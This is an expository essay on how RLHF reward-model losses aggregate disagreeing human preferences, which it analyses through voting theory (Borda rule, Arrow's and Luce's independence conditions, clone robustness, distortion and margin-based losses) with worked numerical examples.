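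A small change to the example illustrates the case against the rule. Suppose the 45 move Refusal to last place, so that they now rank Hedged over Direct over Refusal. Direct then beats Hedged by 255 points to 245, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. This violates Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin replies that the condition is mainly meant to stop a third candidate from splitting the vote, which cannot have happened here because nobody ranks Refusal first. He proposes a weaker condition that lets the collective order also depend on how many options each person places between the two, and proves that only the Borda rule satisfies it together with several standard requirements.

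Maskin's defence is harder to apply to a chatbot than to an election. The options are whatever texts a model happened to produce for annotators to compare. If the data include only Direct and Hedged, the Borda rule becomes a simple majority vote and Direct wins. The 45 get their compromise only if somebody also collected comparisons with a refusal. For a similar reason, adding near-duplicates of one answer can change the order of the others. Also, unlike Maskin's ignorant observer, a developer may well know that withholding medical information matters more to people than a change of tone.

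Another objection is that the loss favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues trace this objection to critics of the Borda rule in voting theory. A developer may want this effect for medical or legal questions, to avoid answers that part of the public finds unacceptable. It seems less suitable for jokes or fiction, where an inoffensive answer may give nobody much enjoyment.

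### Hidden context and average benefit

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats noise and real disagreement as cases of the same problem, which it calls hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, a fact available to them but not to the model, or a momentary lapse of attention. The reward model has to combine all these cases in a single score, and the theorem shows that it does so by the Borda rule.

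Their main example is a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

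Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so it raises welfare. But the votes, which leave out the size of each gain or loss, are 80 to 20 against mentioning it, and a Bradley-Terry model scores the answer without the grant higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If customers had reported their benefits as numbers, a model fitted to those numbers by least squares would have learned the average and favoured mentioning the grant.

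Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda rule can reduce welfare even when the majority prefers the higher-welfare option in every pair, so the problem is not just a majority outvoting a minority. The table shows their example, with Borda scores calculated as above.

| Answer | Benefit to each person | Average benefit | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.60 |
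| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

Here the 10% who get only 1 from B are among the 40% who get nothing from A. Answer A beats both others by 60 to 40 and has more than twice the average benefit of B, but the reward model ranks B first. This isn't obviously a mistake. Someone who cares most about the people who get least would choose C, which guarantees everyone 2. Each answer is best by one reasonable standard, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies the Borda standard without anyone having chosen it.

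The difference arises because the Borda rule uses only a person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rule amounts to replacing each person's benefit from an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging. A person's favourite answer therefore counts the same whether it pays for college or saves a minute of reading. They don't think this is always bad, since a system that follows the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

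If people's deviations from the average benefit are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit, under a mild further condition. Pure noise often has these properties, and it needn't follow the Gumbel distribution. The standard loss is therefore fairly reliable in the situation it was derived for. But the distribution is not the same for every answer when one answer divides people more than the other answers do, as the Pell Grant and the Direct answer both do.

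A better loss cannot fix this using comparisons alone. Suppose everyone gets a benefit of 0 from answer A, while half of people get 3 from answer B and the other half get −1. B is better, with an average benefit of 1. If B's benefits were instead 1 and −3, its average would be −1 and A would be better. The votes split 50 to 50 in both cases, so any method that uses only votes gives the same result in both and is wrong in at least one.

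### Can annotators gain by lying?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if the loss works as the Borda voting rule, it shares a well-known weakness of that rule, which is that people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The 55 annotators who favour Direct could do this. Hedged wins because they honestly rank it second. If they claimed to prefer Refusal to Hedged, Hedged would lose wins while Direct's total stayed the same. With honest votes, Hedged has 145 wins and Direct has 110, so Direct comes first if at least 36 of the 55 lie. If all 55 lie, Hedged also falls behind Refusal, although all 100 annotators prefer Hedged to Refusal.

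Dai and Fleisig think this is a less pressing problem for RLHF than for elections, because annotators compare only a small sample of the enormous range of possible answers, and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner. They cite research on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. Their view seems right for paid annotators, who rarely know what the others are judging and have little at stake. It is weaker for a company that learns from its own users' feedback, because users have a stake in the answers and can organise.

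### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to keep a record of the disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

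$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, the categorical one, learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

The normal version can reproduce the votes of the hundred annotators almost perfectly by giving Direct a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 1, and placing Hedged at 0 and Refusal just below, both with almost no spread. The wide spread for Direct shows that people disagree about it, which the single score hides, but it doesn't determine which answer the developer should choose. A developer who maximises the mean will choose Direct, while one who wants to avoid very bad outcomes might compare the answers at the first percentile of their scores, where Hedged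 comes first and Direct comes last, at about −2.2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B without information about which standard applied to each pair. They measured the effect of hidden context by the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop when both kinds of labels are used shows that the method can detect an unrecorded mixture of standards.

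They then used prompts designed to get chatbots past their safety training, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the unsafe answer in 25% of cases. When the researchers compared answers at the first percentile, the categorical version reduced this to 13% and the normal version to 20%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. But when they compared answers by their means, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, preferring the unsafe answer in 30% to 32% of cases. The improvement came from the decision to be cautious about answers on which the labels disagree, a value judgment that developers still have to make themselves when they use the new loss.

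The experiment is weaker evidence of how much hidden context ordinary datasets contain. With the original labels, the prompt indicated which standard applied, so the context was not really hidden from the reward models. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they did.

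### When does the standard method pick the majority winner?

Many people would say that an answer that beats every other in a majority vote should rank first. Direct is such an answer, but the Bradley-Terry loss ranks it second. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works so well in practice, despite failing this basic test, because developers rarely collect the kind of data on which it fails.

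Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost. Every share $p(a,b)$ in the data is then either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats, and an answer that beats all of them gets the highest score. They prove that under this assumption the standard loss always finds the majority winner, if the data contain one. It also recovers the complete ranking if the recorded majorities form one without cycles.

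The assumption is plausible for much of the data that developers have used. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of its method, in which a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. But a "majority" in such data is one person's vote. Suppose a developer has a different random member of the hundred annotators judge each of the three pairs. Direct wins both its comparisons about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), and Hedged wins both of its own 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the votes form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. The loss finds the majority winner in the data whenever there is one, but most of the time that isn't the answer that wins among the hundred people. If a single annotator judges all three pairs, the top answer is that person's favourite, which is Direct in 55% of cases.

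The guarantee weakens further when a reward model learns from many prompts at once, as all real ones do. Suppose a thousand users ask much the same question, and for each user one random annotator judges each pair of answers. Direct beats Hedged about 550 times and loses about 450 times. The prompts contain no information about which annotator judged the answers, so the model cannot fit each verdict separately. It must fit its scores to the whole mixture, and by the theorem those scores rank Hedged first.

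Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several votes on each pair train on the majority's choice instead, which makes the loss rank answers by how many other answers each one beats.

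## Does it matter whether people compare two answers or rank several?

Training on the majority's choice changes how a developer counts the votes on each pair. A developer can also change the annotators' task by showing them three or more answers at once and asking them to rank the answers or just pick the best one. When annotators disagree, the choice of task can change which answer gets the highest score.

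### From pairs to rankings

In the Plackett-Luce model, the annotator repeatedly picks the best remaining answer, and the chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. A ranking of $K$ answers, from the best $y_1$ to the worst $y_K$, therefore has the probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

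The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, added up over all the rankings. With two answers there is only one factor. If $d$ is the first answer's lead in score, dividing the top and bottom of that factor by the exponential of the first answer's score gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

Developers who collect rankings usually split them into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so OpenAI's rankings of four to nine answers yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons each. Pairs are still the norm in 2026. Halpern and colleagues describe them as the typical data for reward models and note that developers often convert rankings into pairs. Other methods, called "listwise", keep the ranking whole, and Raheja and Pochhi connect these with the Plackett-Luce model.

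Splitting rankings into pairs affects how much each annotator counts. Someone who ranks nine answers supplies six times as many pairs as someone who ranks four, unless the developer corrects for this. Under Plackett-Luce, the first person supplies eight choices and the second supplies three.

If everyone's rankings follow a single Plackett-Luce model, the chance of placing one answer above another is the Bradley-Terry probability for the same scores. With enough data, comparing pairs and ranking several answers therefore both lead to those scores. The two methods can lead to different scores when annotators want different things.

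### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Suppose a user asks about a political dispute. Answer A argues for one side, C argues for the other, and B presents both. Half the annotators rank A over B over C, and the other half rank C over B over A. Each pair splits 50–50, so a pairwise loss gives all three answers the same score.

Plackett-Luce gives a different result. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the exponentials of the three scores. Only their ratios matter, so set $a = 1$. The two halves mirror each other, so $c = 1$ as well. Each of the two rankings then has the probability

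$$\frac{1}{2+b}\cdot\frac{b}{1+b} = \frac{b}{(2+b)(1+b)}$$

To find the $b$ that makes this as large as possible, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{b} = \frac{1}{2+b} + \frac{1}{1+b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (2+b)(1+b) = b(3+2b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b^2 = 2$$

B therefore gets a weight of √2, while A and C each get 1. The fitted model predicts that an annotator will choose B first with probability √2/(2+√2), or about 41%, although no annotator does.

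With equal scores, the model would predict that B wins a third of the first choices and half of the second choices, or 0.83 wins per ranking. B actually loses every first choice and wins every second one, which is 1 win per ranking, so training raises its score. Losing to the favourite among three answers lowers B's score by less than beating the one remaining answer raises it.

A developer could just as well build the ranking from the bottom, with the annotator first picking the worst answer, then the worse of the other two. This makes no difference for a single pair, but for three answers the same calculation gives B a weight of √2 for being the *worst*, so B comes last. The model predicts that 41% of annotators will pick B as the worst answer, although again none of them does.

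The two versions make opposite assumptions about compromise answers. The usual version assumes that an answer some people rank second is probably the favourite of others, while the reversed version assumes that an answer some people rank second to last is probably the worst for others. Both fit these annotators equally badly, giving each of the two actual rankings a probability of 17% when half the annotators gave it. A developer therefore can't choose between them on predictive accuracy, and choosing one because it favours balanced answers, or because it doesn't, is a value judgment. Asking for less than a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem. If annotators name only their favourite, B gets no votes and comes last, while if they name only the worst answer, B comes first.

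The direction also matters for the hundred annotators who disagreed about frankness. Plackett-Luce fitted to their rankings from the top down puts Hedged clearly first and predicts that only 27% of people will pick Direct as their favourite, when 55% do. Plackett-Luce fitted from the bottom up puts Direct ahead of Hedged by less than 0.01. The bottom-up version fits slightly better here, with an average loss of 1.51 per ranking against 1.55, which is some evidence in its favour.

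### Two conditions with the same name

These odd results come from an assumption that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made in 1959, under which the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on offer. For any set $S$ that contains both $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P(a \text{ chosen from } S)}{P(b \text{ chosen from } S)} = e^{\,r(a)-r(b)}$$

Luce's condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it applies to the probabilities with which one person chooses. Arrow's condition of the same name applies to the collective order of two options. A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition and violate Arrow's, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes the first but its loss produces a Borda ranking, which violates the second.

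The best-known counterexample to Luce's condition involves buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits it to the economist Gerard Debreu. Suppose half of all passengers prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones. Two companies make identical red buses, and passengers choosing between those two split evenly. Every pair of buses then splits 50–50, so all three buses get the same score, and Luce's condition predicts that each will attract a third of the passengers. That would put two thirds of them on red buses, even though half prefer blue.

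Luce's condition holds for each passenger here but fails for the group. A passenger who loves red takes a red bus whenever there is one and picks between the companies at random. Removing one company doesn't change that passenger's odds between the other red bus and the blue one. The same is true of a passenger who always takes blue. But across all passengers, the ratio of red bus 1 to the blue bus is 1:1 when only those two are on offer and 1:2 when all three are. Assuming the condition holds for the group puts the blue passengers at a disadvantage, because their favourite comes in only one version.

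The condition can also fail for a single person. Someone torn between the colours might toss a coin for red or blue, and toss another for the company only if red wins. Some people are drawn to the middle of whatever range they see, which *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) models as picking a position in an order, such as the second of three. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) recounts Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who, out of politeness, won't take the last apple from the basket but will take the same apple if there is another one.

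Peitler and Schlag also separate two demands in Arrow's work. Arrow's stated condition is that a collective choice from a menu of options may not depend on how people rank options outside the menu. In the familiar version, the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. That follows only if we add a second demand, which Arrow made tacitly, that the collective ranking stay the same when the menu changes. Peitler and Schlag think both demands are too strict. In an example they take from David Pearce, one plan gives four of five kindergarten children 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth child dies of a disease that the other plan cures. A planner who looks only at how the children rank the two plans will choose the toys. The planner could see what is wrong with that choice by looking at how the children rank other outcomes, such as their own deaths.

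The Bradley-Terry loss meets Arrow's stated condition because it uses no opinions about answers outside the training data. But it fails the tacit condition, because adding Refusal to the comparisons moves Hedged ahead of Direct.

### Who chooses the answers that people compare?

The result also depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues' version of the Borda theorem accounts for this: if developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool, the loss ranks answers by their chance of beating a random answer from the pool.

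For the hundred annotators, let $p$ be the share of refusals in the pool. Against a refusal, Direct wins 55% of the time and Hedged 100%, so Direct is 45 points behind. Against any other answer, Direct does 5 points better than Hedged, if a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as 50–50. Direct's overall lead is therefore

$$0.05\,(1-p) - 0.45\,p = 0.05 - 0.5\,p$$

Direct comes first if refusals make up less than 10% of the pool, and Hedged comes first if they make up more, even if no annotator's preferences change. A developer who samples from a cautious model that often refuses will therefore end up rewarding warnings, while one who filters out refusals to save annotators' time will end up rewarding frankness.

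*Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford's course on learning from human preferences, gives more ordinary causes of the same effect, such as oversampling long or controversial answers. The choice of pairs matters even if everybody gives the same scores. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that DPO's guarantees depend on having a sufficiently informative set of answers and devoting enough of the comparisons to informative pairs. Experiments can help to answer this question of accuracy, but they cannot determine the right share of refusals when people disagree about them.

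One could defend using the pool of answers unadjusted if it resembles the model's normal output, because a high score then means that an answer improves on what users would otherwise get. However, this makes the model's existing habits part of the standard for judging new answers.

### Should nine paraphrases count nine times?

Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Hedged came first when the pool contained one answer of each kind. Suppose the pool instead contains nine paraphrases of Direct, one Hedged answer and one Refusal. Refusals are then only 1 in 11 answers, or 9%, so Direct comes first. Nine paraphrases of Hedged would also put Direct first, because they too make refusals rare.

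Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman introduced "independence of clones", the requirement that adding duplicates of a candidate should not change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt it to nearly identical texts in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. In their version, adding an answer very close to an existing one should give the two almost equal scores and barely change the others. They prove that the standard loss fails this test, even with unlimited data.

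Their remedy is to weight each answer by how unusual it is. Imagine all possible answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ of a candidate is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and the loss becomes

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

plus a small penalty on large scores. In one of their examples the space is a square with candidates at three of its corners, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth candidate appears right next to one of the outer two, the neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, and the other two candidates keep 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the newcomer is to its neighbour, the less the others change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the new loss passes their test, provided that people's rewards change only gradually from one point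 in the space to the next.

They also tried both losses on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained with the standard loss gave romance the highest average score on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the scores hardly changed. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. They add that a model simply asked to describe Paris may not produce answers that fall so neatly into categories.

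Someone still has to decide which answers are similar for the weighted loss. Procaccia and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The embeddings of "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" may be close, but people's opinions of the two answers would differ sharply, so the condition for the proof would fail. Halpern and colleagues note that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two answers count as close.

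That decision can change which answer wins. The weighted loss ranks answers by their weighted share of wins, so for the hundred annotators the 10% threshold now applies to the weight of Refusal. If a developer treats Direct, Hedged and Refusal as equally distinct kinds of answer, Refusal has a weight of one third and Hedged wins. If the developer instead considers the space of all possible wordings, Refusal might have little weight because refusals sound so alike, and if that weight were below 10%, Direct would win. With this loss, the result depends on a judgment about which differences between answers matter, rather than on how many paraphrases the model happened to write.

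### What rankings reveal about groups

When half the annotators rank A over B over C and half rank the reverse, the pairs look exactly as they would if everyone tossed a coin. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a similar case to prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the mix of tastes in a population. Suppose half the people have tastes exactly opposite to the other half's, so that a score gap of $z$ for one half is $-z$ for the other. The share who prefer the first answer is then

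$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12$$

for any $z$, so a bitterly divided population gives the same votes as an indifferent one, however many people take part. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers a further possibility, that some of the split comes from people who had no preference but had to pick a side.

A single choice among three answers can separate the divided population from the indifferent one. The divided annotators pick A half the time, C half the time and B never, while people who choose at random pick each answer a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use an identity that recovers whole rankings of three options from such choices:

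$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three})$$

It works because anyone who ranks $j$ above $k$ either ranks $j$ first or ranks $i$ above both. In the example, half the annotators prefer B to C and nobody ranks B first, so that half must rank A first, B second and C third.

With more than three answers, the proofs need assumptions about the form of people's tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. Under this assumption, asking each person to choose once among three answers is enough to identify the distribution of weights, given unlimited people and enough variety in the answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people's benefits follow a joint normal distribution, so liking one option can be correlated with liking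 or disliking another. They prove that best-of-three choices determine these correlations and that comparisons of pairs never do.

Asking each person for more than one comparison is another way to learn about groups. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough under mild conditions. Datasets often don't have many more than that. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

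To make use of richer data, a developer also needs a loss that allows for groups. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which is about robots, uses a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, where each group has its own scores and share of the population. Two groups of equal size can reproduce the rankings of A, B and C almost perfectly, whereas a single model gave each one 17%. Chidambaram and colleagues sort annotators into such groups while training a separate language model for each group. They estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, retrain the models with those probabilities as weights, and repeat the two steps. However, a group in the fitted model may not be a group of people. *Comparison-Based Choices* notes that the same mixture can describe a population with different habits or one person whose habits vary from one choice to the next.

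Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much best-of-three choices help by using a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others that person would prefer. On artificial data with strong correlations and no option better on average, their model was right 79% of the time when it learned from best-of-three choices and 50%, no better than chance, when it learned from pairs. The gains on real data were smaller, from 65% to 68% for sushi preferences and from 56% to 61% for the most-rated Netflix films. A simple model with one shared set of scores reached 66% and 61% on the same data, because some sushi and films are more popular than others.

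The richer model made more difference when the researchers used it to design a sushi menu. With the simple model, the two-item menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which tend to please the same people. With the model trained on best-of-three choices, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna, and more people found their favourite on the menu. Sea urchin divides people and appeals more to those who care less for tuna. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer is closer to a menu of one item, and for that menu both models gave fatty tuna.

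## Should a strong preference count for more than a weak one?

When a kitchen serves only one dish, a diner who slightly prefers tuna may get it even though another diner can't stand it. Whether that is a good choice depends on how strongly each diner feels, which neither comparisons nor rankings record.

Suppose each of the hundred annotators gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. The table shows two possibilities. In the first case, the 55 find the warnings in the Hedged answer a small nuisance, while the 45 strongly object to the Direct answer. In the second, the warnings make it hard for the 55 to find information they need, and the 45 hardly care which answer they get.

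| | Direct | Hedged | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, each of the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case, each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First case, average | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
| Second case, each of the 55 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second case, each of the 45 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second case, average | 0.595 | 0.245 | 0.09 |

Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry loss puts Hedged first in both. Hedged is the best answer in the first case, but in the second it provides less than half the welfare of Direct. Maskin's inference from rankings to strength of preference holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out the second case.

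### How much welfare can a method lose?

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, which is the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a method obtains, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 3 may obtain only a third of the achievable welfare. In the second case above, the ratio for Hedged is 0.595/0.245, or 2.4, and it grows without limit as the benefits of Hedged shrink towards zero. Always choosing Direct is no safer, because the 55 might care very little and the 45 a great deal. Tossing a coin between Direct and Hedged limits the distortion to 2. Since nobody prefers Refusal to Hedged, one of these two answers must have the highest welfare, and the coin picks it half the time.

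These calculations assume that people always choose the answer they like better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get more hopeful results by assuming that people are inconsistent. In their model, person $i$ gets a benefit $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from answer $y$, and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b))\big)$$

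Gölz and colleagues assume that κ, which sets how reliably people choose the answer they like better, is the same for everyone. (They call it β, but here β stands for the pull towards the reference policy.) They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately, with a policy that can give the answers any probabilities.

Vote shares contain some information about the strength of preferences, because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. Gölz and colleagues suggest a κ of about 4.6, at which people choose their favourite answer over their least favourite, a difference of 1 in benefit, 99% of the time. When the difference is 0.1, they choose the answer that benefits them more 61% of the time. The shares don't rise in proportion to strength, however. A difference ten times as large puts the share 49 points above one half instead of 11, which is only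 about four times as far.

The worst-case loss depends on how much the logistic curve flattens. Its slope at zero is 1/4, and its average slope from zero to κ, the widest possible gap, is $(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. The ratio of the two is

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person judges only one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\kappa)$. When κ is 4.6, this bound is 2.34, so for every method there are populations in which it gets at most 43% of the achievable welfare.

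Their proof uses a population like this one: 5% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 95% get 0.0225 from every answer except the special one. The 5% nearly always vote for the special answer. The 95% vote against it only 52.6% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too, so the data don't show which answer is special. Yet its average benefit is 0.05, compared with 0.021 for each of the others.

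If people judge several pairs each, a method could in principle find the special answer from the pattern in each person's choices. But the bound still holds for any method that gives no more than an even share of its probability to an answer that loses every majority vote. All the standard methods meet this condition. The table shows their guarantees.

| Method | Free to leave the reference policy | Kept close to the reference policy |
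|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | $D(\kappa)$ | $D(\kappa)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | more than $D(\kappa)$, at most $D(\kappa)^2$ | can grow exponentially with κ |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound in both columns. For RLHF without a limit, the worst case is somewhere between 2.34 and 5.5 when κ is 4.6, and at least about twice the best possible value when κ is large.

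The right-hand column is about the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Gölz and colleagues instead study a hard limit on the divergence, and show that any policy trained with a penalty is also the best policy under some limit. An example with three answers, adapted from their proof, shows how training under a limit can go wrong. Suppose 95% of people get a benefit of 1 from a Thorough answer, 0.22 from a Brief one and 0 from an Odd one. The other 5% get 1 from Odd and 0 from the other two. Almost all the comparisons involve Thorough, perhaps because the annotators judged a stronger model's answers. But the reference policy almost never gives the Thorough answer and the limit keeps it rare, so the trained policy must in effect choose between Brief and Odd.

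At a κ of 4.6, Odd beats Thorough more often than Brief does (5.9% of comparisons against 5.1%) because the few people who love Odd vote for it reliably. The reward model scores Odd higher, and training moves the policy towards it. But about 70% of people would choose Brief over Odd in a direct comparison, and Brief's average benefit is four times as high. In a similar example with a κ of 10, the ratio is more than 500. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if developers don't draw the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

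The example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on the same mismatch and re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

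Worst cases may also be rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, assuming that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. The theory guarantees nothing here, because such choices show which coffee a person prefers but not by how much. Even so, when Nash learning chose one mixture of coffees for everyone, the average ratio for the worst-off of six overlapping groups was only 1.28. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups reduced this to 1.08. However, an even mixture of all four coffees, with no training, scored 1.12, so Nash learning had made the worst-off group worse off. The experiment also kept every mixture fairly close to the even one, which limited how badly any method could do.

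### Asking annotators how much they care

Instead of inferring strength from inconsistency, a developer can ask about it. For Meta's Llama 2 models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, had annotators choose the better answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The reward model used these labels through a margin $m$ in the loss:

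$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

When two answers have equal scores, the loss on a comparison is 0.69 without a margin, 1.31 with a margin of 1 and 3.05 with a margin of 3. A larger margin therefore makes training push the scores apart more strongly. Touvron and colleagues tried two scales for the margin.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
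|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The choice between these scales can decide which answer wins. Suppose 60 people find answer A negligibly better than B, which is close to having no preference, and 40 find B significantly better than A. Write $z$ for A's lead in score. The total loss is

$$L(z) = -60\log\sigma(z) - 40\log\sigma(-z-m)$$

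and it is lowest where

$$60\,\sigma(-z) = 40\,\sigma(z+m)$$

A leads by 0.41 without a margin and by 0.03 with the small scale, where $m$ is 1. With the large scale, $m$ is 3 and B leads by 0.48. B overtakes A when $m$ exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10.

The formula also limits how much strength can count. When the scores are equal, each vote pushes them apart with a force of $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 for a negligible preference, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. The force can never exceed 1, so a strong preference counts at most twice as much as a negligible one, and a minority of less than a third cannot win, however strong its preferences are. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of customers gained 10 from hearing about the grant and 80% lost 1, so no margin for the 20% would make the reward model favour mentioning it.

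Another loss multiplies each comparison's term by the strength of the preference, instead of subtracting a margin inside the logarithm, and has no such limit. If the weights are 10 and 1 for the two groups of customers, the total weight is 200 for mentioning the grant and 80 against, and the answer that mentions it leads by ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the weights equal people's true gains and losses, the answer with the higher welfare wins in any single pair. A developer who uses strength labels therefore has to decide how far a few people's strong preferences can outweigh many people's weak ones, and makes part of that decision by choosing the form of the loss, before anyone has chosen the numbers.

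### Does counting strength improve the models?

Touvron and colleagues compared their two scales with the plain loss by measuring how often the helpfulness reward model's rankings matched annotators' choices on new comparisons.

| Accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
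| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

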